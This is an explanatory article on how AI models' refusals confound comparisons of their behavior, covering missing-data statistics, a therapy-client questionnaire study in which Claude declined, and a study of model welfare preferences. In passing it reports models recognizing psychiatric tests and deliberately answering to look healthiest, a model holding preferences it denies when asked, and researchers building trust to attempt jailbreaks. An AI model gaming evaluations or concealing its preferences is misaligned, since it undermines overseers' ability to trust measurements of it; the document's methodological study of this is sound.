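# Refusals to take part as a confound in comparisons of AI models' behavior

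## What a refusal does to a comparison between models

A refusal to take part is a response in which an AI model declines a question, a role or a task, so that the researcher cannot make the intended measurement. Such refusals matter most in studies that compare models. In the usual design, a researcher writes a set of prompts (called items when they belong to a test or questionnaire) and sends the same set to several language models, often several times each, because a model can reply differently to the same prompt. The researcher then scores every reply and compares the models' averages. If one model averages 40 and another 20, the researcher interprets the gap as a difference in honesty, political leaning, medical knowledge or whatever the items measure.

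Comparing two models' averages works only if both averages cover the same items. If a model declines half the questionnaire, its average covers only the other half, and the items it declines usually follow some pattern. Refusal rates can also differ widely between models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that compliance, full or partial, ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Harmful prompts are an extreme case, but the spread can be even wider on other material. *VISTA* (2026) covers six models that answer questions about images of people. Four refused at most 2.2% of the time, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the ethnic group of the person in the image.

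A confound is something that varies along with the thing being compared and can produce a difference in scores by itself. When a researcher compares models' behavior, willingness to answer is a confound because it also varies from model to model. (Specialists in causal inference would call this selection bias and keep "confound" for a common cause of two variables, but psychologists use the word more loosely, and the loose sense fits here.) Willingness and behavior are separate properties, since two models can agree on every item they both answer and still differ enormously in how much they answer. A researcher can use a negative control, here a comparison in which no model refuses, to check whether a gap persists when willingness can't cause it.

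### Why models decline different things

Models learn to refuse during post-training, when a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on ratings of its replies. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) annotated more than 8,600 instances from public post-training datasets and identified 16 categories of refusal. The main division is between requests a model cannot fulfil, because it lacks the information or the tool, and requests it should not fulfil. Developers keep most of their own datasets private, so an outsider generally has to test a commercial model to find out what it will decline.

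Developers also write policies that guide the training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It says Claude should generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. A questionnaire does solicit opinions, so this line does not require a refusal, but a model trained on it could plausibly be more reticent in a political survey than a rival trained without it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Developers commonly override defaults through system instructions, text that a product places ahead of the user's message. The same model can therefore take part in a study conducted through one product and decline in a study conducted through another.

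Even with the product held fixed, the wording of the prompt affects how often models refuse, and the same change can have opposite effects on different models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) includes a test in which models vote on Swiss ballot questions. Google's Gemini refused 98% of the brief German versions but only 13% when the prompt supplied full context. xAI's Grok refused more often with the longer prompts, at rates of 22–27% in German and 50–73% in French, compared with under 9% elsewhere. So there may be no format in which all the models would take part equally, and rewriting a prompt to get more answers from one model can lead another to refuse more often.

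Some refusals come from outside the model. Researchers may reach a model through an app, a developer interface or a reseller, any of which may add its own filters. Google notes that a content filter on its cloud platform can block a prompt before the model receives it. Providers also report blocks differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request to the Gemini developer interface fails with an error code. The adjustable filters there are off by default for recent models, but protections against core harms such as child endangerment stay on. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a separate classifier intervenes, the request technically succeeds, and the response has a field that marks it as a refusal and may include a few words of text.

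A script that discards errors and scores everything else would then drop Google's blocks without recording them and score Anthropic's as very short, very bad answers. Anthropic also recommends a fallback, in which a second Claude model answers the blocked request. This is sensible in a product, but a researcher who does not record which model replied will attribute one model's answers to another.

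### Kinds of non-response

Non-response is a wider term than refusal and covers any missing usable answer. The response rate is the share of prompts for which a model gave an answer the researcher could score. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | The model objects to the request as harmful or improper | Asked how to open a neighbor's lock, the model replies that it will not help with break-ins |
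| Role refusal | The model declines to speak as the character the study assigns | Asked to answer as a 60-year-old farmer, the model replies that it is an AI and has no farm |
| Abstention | The model replies that it does not know | Asked for a village's population in 1840, the model replies that it has no reliable figure |
| Evasion | The reply discusses the question and never answers it | Asked yes or no about a new tax, the model lists considerations on both sides |
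| Malformed or truncated output | The scoring program cannot read the reply, or the reply breaks off | Asked for a number from 1 to 10, the model writes "fairly high", or stops mid-sentence at the length limit |
| Technical block | A filter or a failed connection returns no answer from the model | The researcher's script receives an error code |

Real replies often fit more than one of these rows. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, classified every reply before scoring any, and counted truncation separately because a reply can hit the length limit and still contain a readable answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) covers questions that can't be answered from the accompanying image, where the right response is to decline for lack of evidence. A model that declines on safety grounds gives no sign that it detected the missing evidence, so the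 study counts evidence-based refusals separately from other refusals. It also flags any reply that contains both refusal language and a real attempt at an answer.

Replies that refuse but still contain a number do the most damage when a program extracts whatever number it finds. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models estimated how people in various societies rate everyday behavior. GPT-5 declined in 195 of 82,935 calls, and some of those refusals contained a number on the right scale. These numbers were general estimates rather than estimates for the society in question, so the researchers excluded them. The researchers also caused some missing data themselves. Because of a parsing fault, the dataset had a stored rating for only 15.6% of 67,340 GPT-5 calls, although the team had saved the complete reply for every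 one. Before correcting the resulting figures, the team had already used them to develop preregistered hypotheses.

The wording of a refusal does not reliably show its cause. When Li and colleagues sorted refusals by the reason the model gave, 70% cited ethics, 6% the developer's rules and 1% a lack of ability, while 23% gave no reason. Since training on a company policy can produce a refusal phrased entirely as a moral objection, these categories describe only the wording. They are still worth recording, because a researcher who records every refusal as "no answer" cannot separate the different kinds later.

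### Three ways for answers to go missing

Survey statisticians dealt with unanswered questions long before anyone tested chatbots. Their standard vocabulary goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. Before that, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that gaps arose totally at random. The now familiar set of three mechanisms developed largely outside Rubin's paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin never mentioned "missing completely at random" in the paper and wrote instead of data "observed at random".

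*Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation* (Guan, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) defines the mechanisms of nonresponse in surveys of people, and the definitions also apply to models. For one prompt given to one model, let R be 1 if a usable answer comes back and 0 if not. Let x be everything the researcher can observe about the case (the model, topic and language), and let y be the answer, whether or not the model gives it. The mechanisms differ in what the probability of an answer, P(R = 1 | x, y), depends on.

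If that probability is constant, answers are missing completely at random. Failed connections come closest to this case. The cultural-norms study lost 74 GPT-5 calls to failed requests. If the failures had nothing to do with the prompts, the remaining answers are a fair sample of the full set, and the researcher loses only some precision.

If the probability that an answer is missing depends on x but, once x is fixed, not on y, answers are missing at random. The name is misleading, because the gaps can follow a strong pattern and are random only within groups that the researcher can observe. A plausible example comes from *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), which compared English and Norwegian. About 110 responses appeared to break off early, 69% of them in conditions with Norwegian output. This is probably because models split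 Norwegian into more tokens (the word fragments they process), so a Norwegian answer reaches a fixed limit of 1,000 tokens sooner. Comparing like with like within each language corrects for the truncations if language and model fully explain them, but not if long answers also differ in content from short ones. Content filters in the same study removed another 26 responses, all of them to Norwegian prompts, so the experiment had two kinds of gap, one tied to the prompt language and the other to the output language.

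Answers are missing not at random if the probability that an answer is missing still depends on y after the researcher has allowed for x. For example, a model might get a list of politicians' claims, confirm the true ones and decline to comment on the false ones. Every answer it gives is "true", so a researcher who drops the refusals would conclude that it believes politicians 100% of the time, and could not detect the mistake from the remaining answers. Guan and colleagues describe the same problem in human health surveys, where trust in health authorities may affect both whether a person responds and what the survey would find.

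We cannot establish from the observed answers alone that a gap is harmless, because the answers we would need are missing. Finding all the refusals in one model does not settle the question either, because the model's identity is part of x. Whether the gap is harmless depends on whether, for that model, the declined items would have drawn different answers from the accepted ones.

A person who leaves the income question blank still has an income, but it is much less clear that a language model has an answer to a question it refuses. A researcher could reword the prompt, forbid refusals, or alter the model's internal workings so that it complies, and each method might produce a different "missing" answer. So y is well defined only once the researcher has specified which method's answer counts.

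### One set of replies and four results

Suppose a researcher gives two models the same 100 yes/no questions. Model A answers all 100 and says yes to 40. Model B answers 50, says yes to 10 of those, and refuses the rest. Model A says yes twice as often as Model B if the researcher excludes the refusals, and four times as often if the researcher counts them as no.

Suppose models A and B are asked the same 100 yes-or-no questions. A answers all of them and says yes to 40, while B refuses 50 and says yes to 10 of the rest. Dropping the refusals, which statisticians call complete-case analysis, gives a yes rate of 40% for A and 20% for B. Scoring each refusal as a "no" lowers B's rate to 10%. A more cautious researcher calculates the range of rates B could have had if it had answered everything, which runs from 10% if all 50 missing answers would have been "no" to 60% if all would have been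 "yes". These limits are called worst-case bounds, and they move further apart as the share of missing answers grows. The researcher can also compare the models on only the 50 questions both answered. If A said yes to 10 of those, both models have a rate of 20%.

| Treatment of B's refusals | A | B | Question that the figures answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 40% | 20% | When each model answers, how often is the answer yes? |
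| Score them as "no" | 40% | 10% | Out of everything the researcher sent, how often did a yes come back? |
| Fill in every possibility | 40% | 10% to 60% | What could B's rate on all 100 items be, with no assumption about the refused ones? |
| Keep only shared items | 20% | 20% | On the items that both models accept, do their rates differ? |

These figures are all arithmetically correct and come from the same replies. The 20-point gap in the top row comes entirely from the choice of items. A said yes to 10 of the 50 items that B answered (20%) and to 30 of the 50 that B refused (60%). B's 20% would be a fair estimate for the whole questionnaire if its refusals were missing completely at random, but A's answers give some reason to doubt this, since they differ so much between the refused items and the rest. If the refusals followed topic, the researcher might try to correct for topic, but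 only for topics on which B answered at least some items. Where B refused every item on a topic, the researcher could only extrapolate from other models or guess.

The second row mixes willingness with behavior, and the mixture is a simple product:

share of all prompts answered yes = response rate × share of answers that are yes

Model B answered 50 of the 100 items and said "yes" to 20% of those, so its rate over all items is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%. A third model that answered every item and said "yes" to 10 would also get 10%, but it would have said "no" 90 times, compared with B's 40. Whether this is a problem depends on what a "yes" means. If it means that the model gave instructions for a burglary, a refusal is much the same as a "no", and 10% is the figure to report. If it means that the model agreed that taxes are too high, a refusal is neither a "yes" nor a "no".

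The bounds are wide. B might trail A by 30 points or lead it by 20, so the data do not establish which model would say yes more often across the whole questionnaire. Some researchers still report such bounds. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how a user's stated ideology affects models' political answers, gives worst-case ranges alongside a comparison restricted to matched items.

The difference of zero on the shared items covers only the 50 questions that B was willing to answer, which may be the blandest 50. It also compares only totals. A and B could each have said yes to ten completely different items, and they would then disagree on 20 of the 50. The zero also leaves out the most obvious difference between the two models, which is that B took part half as often as A. The results should give the response rates their own line, with 100% for A and 50% for B.

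### Nuisance or finding

Whether to set refusals aside or study them depends on the question. *GYROval* (2026) measures cultural values with two-option items, and refusals get in the way of that measurement. The main analysis leaves them out, and a check replaces each one with the item's most common response. This is reasonable, but it tests only one guess about the missing answers. The guess is also a mild one, since it assumes that a model that differed from the others by refusing would otherwise have answered as most of them did. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), by contrast, studies refusal itself, so it cannot leave refusals out. It sends the same 100 prompts in English and in Somali and subtracts one refusal rate from the other.

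Excluding questions that models refuse to answer can make a comparison fair, but it can also remove some of the most contested material. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey and excludes from its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. One model's refusal can therefore remove a question for all the others. Two of the excluded questions asked where respondents placed themselves on the left–right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Human respondents also skipped these two questions most often, at 14.9% and 13.2%.

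Replacing failed attempts with new ones does not remove the problem either. In one experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model could transfer money to another model, and the researchers replaced each invalid session until they had 20 valid ones or had run 40. Kimi's sessions were invalid 54.8% of the time and Gemini's 23.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no invalid sessions. These failures are not refusals, but replacing them raises the same problem, because the final sample contains only sessions that the model completed, and those may be unusual. The researchers acknowledge that excluding invalid sessions could bias the comparison, and they treat the invalid rate as a separate result.

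Compliance can also cause missing data, as it did when Li and colleagues studied how models phrase their refusals. A model that complied with 38% of the prompts contributed refusals to a smaller and probably more severe set of requests than a model that complied with 8%, so any difference in tone between the two may partly reflect the difference in requests. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison approximate.

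In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. They collected 360 replies on social situations and 360 on practical decisions such as housing assistance. Audits of this kind often discard refusals and score only the remaining text for bias. All the refusals in this study came from Llama 3.1. On the social prompts, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the practical prompts, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Discarding these refusals left out a large difference in how the model treated the two groups.

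Putting the refusals back and scoring them made the comparison worse. A polite refusal contains few biased words, so refusals scored as less biased than real answers on the Bias-Lexicon dictionary. Since most of the refusals concerned North Koreans, that group's average fell, and on the social prompts the ratio of its bias score to the American one dropped from 2.16 to 1.95. Refusing more prompts about a group therefore made the model appear to treat that group better. A second dictionary, HurtLex, did show a rise, but only because it lists the word "can" and the scoring program split "can't" in two. The results also depended on how refusals were detected. On the practical prompts, the original search missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe, an error that would have cut the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

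Every scoring tool in the study rates one reply at a time, but the disparity appears only across replies, so a better tool would not have helped. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the answers that the models completed. They would add a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In the social data, these replies were more common for prompts about Americans, the reverse of the pattern for outright refusals.

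## The therapy-client study and the model that declined

A refusal can remove a model from a comparison. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) cast chatbots as psychotherapy clients and then gave them psychiatric questionnaires. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini took the role, and some of their scores would suggest an anxiety disorder in a person. Claude declined the role, so it has no scores. The researchers called Claude a "negative control" in the first version of the study, from December 2025, and a "comparative case" in their July 2026 revision. The change matters because a negative control is supposed to help us interpret the other models' results, which a comparative case need not do.

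### The sessions and the scores

The researchers took their opening questions from a list written for human therapists, "100 therapy questions to ask clients". They told each model that it was the client and they were the therapist, and promised to keep it "safe, supported and heard". For up to four weeks, they asked about its early years, fears, self-criticism and hopes. They did this partly to build trust that they could later use for jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get a model past its safety training. According to the researchers, Claude kept flagging the exercise as a jailbreak, which was a reasonable guess given that aim.

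The other three models answered at length. Gemini compared the people who rated its replies during training to "strict parents" and called the effects of safety corrections "algorithmic scar tissue". Grok gave a milder account of running into invisible walls, and ChatGPT's answers were more guarded. The researchers had not suggested any of these themes. They call the pattern "synthetic psychopathology" and explicitly say they are not claiming that the models feel anything.

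The researchers then gave the models 22 questionnaires on anxiety, depression, autism, dissociation, shame, personality and more. One of them, the GAD-7, is a standard screen for anxiety. It has seven questions about how often a person has been bothered by problems such as nervousness or uncontrollable worry. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 21, and clinicians usually take 5, 10 and 15 as the thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. The researchers gave each questionnaire in two ways, with one question per prompt and with the whole form at once.

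| Product and mode | GAD-7, one question at a time | GAD-7, whole form at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |
| Claude | no score | no score |

The format had a large effect. When given the whole form, ChatGPT with extended thinking went from moderate anxiety to none, and its score on a separate worry questionnaire fell from 80, the highest possible, to 16, the lowest. Gemini scored higher on the whole form. The researchers attribute the drop for ChatGPT and Grok to the models recognizing the test. When given a whole form, these models often named the test and then deliberately gave the answers that would make them look healthiest.

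The December text describes ChatGPT's GAD-7 scores as "rarely zero", although four of the six are zero. The text and the table also use slightly different cut-offs, so Gemini 3.0 Pro's score of 15 is severe by one and moderate by the other. Each setting has only one score, so readers can't tell how much of any difference is run-to-run variation.

The account of Claude is even less detailed. Khadangi and colleagues report that Claude "repeatedly and firmly refused" the client role, turned the conversation to the researchers' own wellbeing, and would not answer the questionnaires as if they described its inner life. Elsewhere they write that Claude "largely refused the premise" and that it "declines to participate at all". These descriptions differ, since a model that largely refuses may have answered something. The researchers list the modes they used for the other products, but for Claude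 they don't give the model version or say how many attempts they made.

### What a negative control requires

Suppose a chemist testing wells for lead also runs purified water through the same instrument. If the purified water tests positive, something is wrong with the instrument, and she can't trust the well readings either. The purified water is a negative control. It works because she already knows from another source that it contains no lead. It also has to go through the whole procedure and produce a reading that could have come out positive.

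Claude doesn't meet these conditions. If the suspected cause of the distress narratives is the therapy prompts, Claude received them too. If it is training, Claude, like the other models, learned from a large amount of text and then from further training meant to shape its behavior, and nobody had shown in advance that this left it without the supposed inner conflict. Most importantly, the study got no reading from Claude, so Claude is less like the purified water than like a well the chemist wasn't allowed to sample.

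The refusal still shows that therapy prompts don't draw a client's story out of every chatbot. One counterexample is enough to show this, and it doesn't have to be a control. The December text is therefore right about the prompts when it concludes from the refusal that the phenomena are "not inevitable consequences of LLM scaling or therapy prompts" (scaling means training ever larger models).

The researchers also infer that the trauma narratives are an artefact of "particular model families and alignment strategies" and not of the questions. Claude's refusal can't support this. The questions might produce much the same story in any model that accepts the role, and a refusal is no evidence about what Claude would have said if it had accepted. One refusal also can't isolate "alignment, product and safety choices" as the cause, because Claude differs from the other products in many ways, including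 the instructions that its app adds.

The refusal does not show that Claude would have scored low. If we treat its GAD-7 total as missing, the worst-case bounds run from 0 to 21, the entire scale. A reader who sees the words "negative control" may well assume a healthy score of zero, while a reader of the press coverage could get the opposite impression. The Week's *Can AI feel distress?* (2026) lists Claude with Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT as the four models treated as therapy clients, reports that the chatbots produced persistent narratives of distress, and never mentions that Claude declined. It also quotes John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, who draws the more modest lesson that chatbots have biases that can shift with use and over time, whether or not the outputs are intrinsic to the models. That seems reasonable for the three models that answered, but the study has no scores for Claude,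 so we can't judge from it whether Claude's would shift.

The July revision is more careful. Its methods section describes Claude as a comparative case that received the same role and procedure, and its discussion concludes that adopting the narrative "depends on model family, product policy and interaction setting". Claude declined and the others did not, so the claim that role adoption varies is well supported. It is still unknown which of the three factors caused Claude's refusal.

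The revision still treats the refusal as a measurement in one place. Khadangi and colleagues list it with two experimental conditions as evidence that product policies can suppress emotional language "while related structural content remains available". In the experimental conditions, the models answered the questions and the researchers coded the answers. They have no coded replies from Claude, so they can't know what content remains available in it. They also recommend that mental-health chatbots decline to play therapy clients, and they cite Claude as proof that a product can do this. The refusal is sufficient evidence for that claim.

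The revision does contain a proper control elsewhere. In one experiment, the interviewer interrupted halfway through a session to tell the model that its history involved no shame or fear. An interruption might have an effect whatever its content, so in other sessions the interviewer interrupted at the same point with a neutral summary. These control sessions left out only the correction, which was the suspected cause, and the model still produced replies that the researchers could code.

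A similar control for the anxiety scores would have Gemini or Grok play a client with no connection to AI, such as a retired teacher, and take the GAD-7 in that role. If the teacher also scored 15, the original scores would probably reflect how these models play therapy clients in general. For future work, the revision proposes assigning models alternative identities, which is close to this control.

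### Unobserved and undefined scores

Claude may not have a score at all, though so far I have assumed that it does and that the researchers failed to get it.

 

Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. Suppose a trial measures patients' quality of life after a year, and some patients die before then. Their quality of life at one year doesn't exist, which is different from a value that exists but wasn't recorded. Averaging only the survivors can give a badly misleading answer, as in this invented trial of a drug that saves frail patients.

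| Patients | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 60 robust | survive, quality of life 80 | survive, quality of life 80 |
| 40 frail | die, no score | survive, quality of life 40 |
| Average among survivors | 80 | 64 |

The drug kept 40 people alive and harmed nobody. It appears to lower quality of life by 16 points because the average now includes those 40 people.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin set out a general way to handle such cases in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002). They sort patients by what would happen to them under both treatments. Let S(1) be 1 if a patient would survive with the drug and 0 if not, let S(0) be the same without the drug, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the patient's quality of life in each case. Only patients who would survive either way have both a Y(1) and a Y(0), so the effect on quality of life is defined only for them:

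effect = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among patients with S(1) = S(0) = 1

In the example these are the 60 robust patients, and the effect is zero. But each real patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both S(1) and S(0). If the drug never kills anyone, the researcher can work out that 60% of the treated survivors would have lived without it, but not which 60%, so their average could be anything from 53 to 80.

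In the therapy study, accepting the role corresponds to survival, and the GAD-7 total is the outcome. A score lost to a dropped connection is unobserved, and the researcher can get it by running the session again. But a model that never accepts the role never produces a client, so the client's anxiety score is undefined. Even saying that the score lies between 0 and 21 would wrongly imply that it exists. If Claude accepted the role once in fifty attempts, the score would exist for that one session, which is one reason to want a count of attempts.

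After a refusal, unlike after a death, a researcher can try another method, such as asking Claude the seven questions without a client role or jailbreaking it. But the resulting scores wouldn't be those of a client in the original sessions, and a jailbroken Claude's score would be weak evidence about the Claude that people normally use.

A fair comparison of two models then needs a framing that both accept, just as measuring the drug's effect needs patients who would survive with or without it. The original sessions had no framing that both Claude and Gemini accepted. In the revision, Khadangi and colleagues tried some that might suit Claude better. In one, the interviewer invited the models to point out when talk of feelings or memories would be misleading. The models added a disclaimer to 98.9% of their answers and never refused. In another, the models described themselves in the third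 person and in unemotional language. Either framing could have been acceptable to both Claude and the other models, but these experiments did not include Claude.

### What the later zeros mean

The revision adds 525 sessions in four experiments, using two modes of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini, all from families that had already accepted the client role. Studying how willing models vary is reasonable, but the results apply only to willing models, so the revision's conclusions about language models as "a distinct behavioural population" need that qualification.

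One experiment varied the interviewer's style over 100 sessions, 25 per style, and ended each session with the GAD-7, given one question at a time.

| Interviewer's style | Role given to the model | Average GAD-7 | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm alliance | client | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, with each answer reframed | client | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | respondent | 0.04 | 0% |
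| Boundary | none named | 0.00 | 0% |

In one boundary session, the model declined all seven questions, and the dataset recorded its total as zero. The researchers treated the zero as a non-answer and left the session out of the scores, so the boundary average covers 24 sessions. This was the right decision, but the result doesn't depend on it. Even if the missing session had scored the maximum of 21, the boundary average would have been 0.84, far below 13.1.

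The other 24 zeros are harder to interpret. The boundary prompt instructed the model to say so clearly if presenting itself as having feelings or psychiatric symptoms would be misleading, and to describe its functional constraints instead. On the GAD-7, the model was then asked how often it had been bothered by feeling nervous, and it could answer only with a number from 0 to 3, with no option for "this doesn't apply to me". For a model following the boundary prompt, 0 was the only available answer that did not claim a symptom.

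A person who answers "not at all" is reporting that they feel calm. A model that gives the same answer in a boundary session may instead be rejecting the question's premise in the required format. The model may therefore have been refusing in the 24 sessions where it answered 0, much as it did in the one where it declined in words, even though the analysis counts the 24 as free of anxiety and the one as missing. In Frangakis and Rubin's terms, nearly all the boundary sessions can be compared with the warm ones if a 0 is a real answer, but perhaps none can if it is a disguised refusal.

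Either way, the opening prompt has a very large effect on the scores. The researchers attribute this to the relationship between interviewer and model, especially warmth, but the experiment also changed the model's role. Scores averaged 13 or more under both styles that made the model a client and almost zero under the two that did not. The cognitive therapy prompt promised no warmth or safety and still produced the highest scores. Another of the experiments varied role and warmth separately but did not include the GAD-7.

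Khadangi and colleagues also argue that boundary sessions keep the same underlying content in more technical language. The models' answers in those sessions contained an average of 2.74 themes such as training and constraints, compared with 1.99 in the warm sessions. But the boundary prompt asked about functional constraints and how the model was designed to behave, so a model that followed instructions would have produced these themes anyway. The researchers consider the boundary result consistent with both role-play and a stable pattern inside the models, so it can't help decide between them.

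ChatGPT's zeros in the original study raise a similar question about whether it really took part. When given whole forms, all three of its modes scored 0 for anxiety and 0 on both depression questionnaires. They also scored between 58 and 61 out of 64 on an empathy questionnaire, which a model could not do by entering the lowest number everywhere. The pattern looks more like the answers of a job applicant trying to make a good impression on a personality test. ChatGPT filled in the forms, but perhaps without reporting on itself. Some psychological tests for people include questions designed to catch implausibly flattering answers, but the GAD-7 does not.

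ChatGPT's result depends on how a reader classifies these zeros. Its six GAD-7 scores average 3.2, below the threshold for mild anxiety. Without the three whole-form scores, the average rises above the threshold to 6.3. Recognizing the test can't fully explain the zeros, because in the later experiment the models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, including the warm ones with high scores. But the researchers asked about recognition only after the last question, so this shows that the models could identify the test, not that they had it in mind while answering.

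Researchers can also reduce refusals by choosing a prompt that models accept. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, did this when they gave 11 questionnaires, including the GAD-7, to 22 models, none of them from Anthropic. They tried several prompts and kept the one with the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. They counted the answers still missing and did not fill them in. DeepSeek-R1 had 53 missing answers, apparently from formatting failures. GPT-OSS-20B had 17, because it refused on safety grounds or asked for more information about the user.

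Counting the gaps by model and cause is much better than recording them as zeros. The choice of prompt is more debatable. Fedorinina and colleagues chose it without looking at the psychological scores, so they weren't trying to produce a particular profile. But if an opening prompt can move the average GAD-7 score from 0 to 13, the prompt most widely accepted by the models is not necessarily neutral. Their results give some reason for caution, since the anxiety and depression scales were the least stable across repeated runs and settings.

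### A psychiatric assessment in which Claude took part

Another Claude model, Claude Mythos Preview, did talk to an outside psychiatrist. Anthropic described the assessment in April 2026 in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with an early snapshot of the model, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts. The conversations ran in blocks of four to six hours, spread over several half-hour sessions a week, and the model kept no memory between blocks.

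The psychiatrist found a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with an excellent grip on reality, good impulse control and no severe personality disturbance. The model's main emotional states were curiosity and anxiety, and its core concerns were being alone and discontinuous, being unsure of its identity, and feeling compelled to perform and earn its worth. Its neurotic traits included exaggerated worry and self-monitoring.

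This is close to what Khadangi and colleagues found in the other companies' models, where recurring themes included constant self-monitoring and worth that depends on being useful. So the earlier refusal doesn't show that no Claude model would ever talk this way. A separate assessment in the same system card supports this. Eleos AI Research, a group that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, conducted 259 interviews with two snapshots of Mythos Preview. The model readily spoke as though it had experiences, though it usually hedged with phrases like "something that functions like" an emotion.

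None of this supplies the missing score, however. Mythos Preview is a different model from whichever Claude declined in 2025, and the psychiatrist worked with an early snapshot, while the earlier researchers used the public app. The psychiatrist wanted to learn about the model's character and possible wellbeing, whereas the therapy-client study was partly an attempt to set up jailbreaks. A model might reasonably accept one and decline the other. The system card reports no scores from the GAD-7 or any other questionnaire. The psychiatrist's findings are one clinician's interpretation, reached with a method that involves looking for inner conflict, and they appear in a developer's report on its own product. Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory.

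The psychiatrist also designed a test that gave every model the same 400 emotionally charged prompts, meant to provoke eight psychological defenses such as denial and projection, and the same 75 control prompts with no conflict to defend against. The control prompts are much closer to negative controls than Claude was in the therapy-client study, because they leave out the suspected trigger and the model still gives an answer to score. Mythos Preview's responses showed a defense 2% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for Claude Opus 4.

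The test covered only Claude models, so it doesn't compare Claude with Gemini or Grok. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, did the scoring with a clinical rubric that the card does not reproduce. A model that declines to discuss a painful subject might be avoiding it or might simply be declining, and the published rates don't show which way the judge would have scored it.

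## A study of model preferences that had to drop three models

A study can exclude a model that answers most of its questions. In August 2026, Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a usable answer 63% of the time, but Hung excluded it from the main result, along with Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1.

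Hung wanted to know how much of a measured preference comes from the model and how much from the way the question is asked. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models have coherent preferences, but they also used different models, outcomes and questions. Hung varied only the question format and repeated everything five times.

### Five ways to ask

The forced-choice wording comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which models were asked to choose between pairs of described states of the world. The numerical ramp comes from *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), which uses a game whose highest-scoring move has an unwelcome consequence. The examples below are paraphrases or illustrations, not Hung's exact prompts.

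| Format | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Would you prefer a world in which you keep your memories between conversations, or one in which you can leave distressing ones? | A utility fitted to many such choices |
| Numerical ramp | Pick 1, 2 or 3 and get that many points, but 3 also brings a shutdown rated 7 out of 10 | The level at which the model stops picking 3 |
| Verbal ramp | The same game, but 3 brings "intense" criticism | The level at which the model stops picking 3 |
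| Exchange rate | How many hours of free time would make up for an hour of repetitive work? | The logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | If you had to choose between these two outcomes, which would you pick? | A utility fitted to the predicted choices |

A utility here is a number for each outcome, fitted so that the model usually chooses the outcome with the higher number, and does so more reliably when the gap between the two numbers is bigger.

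Mazeika and colleagues also published exchange rates, but they calculated them from forced choices rather than asking for them directly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright, so models were more likely to resist Hung's direct question.

### Refusals by model and format

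Each model received 1,425 calls that should have contributed to a score. The table shows the percentage of those calls that had each outcome.

| Model | Valid | Refused | Malformed | Evasive, hedged or error | Cut off at the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
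| Kimi K3 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 7.2 | 32.4 |

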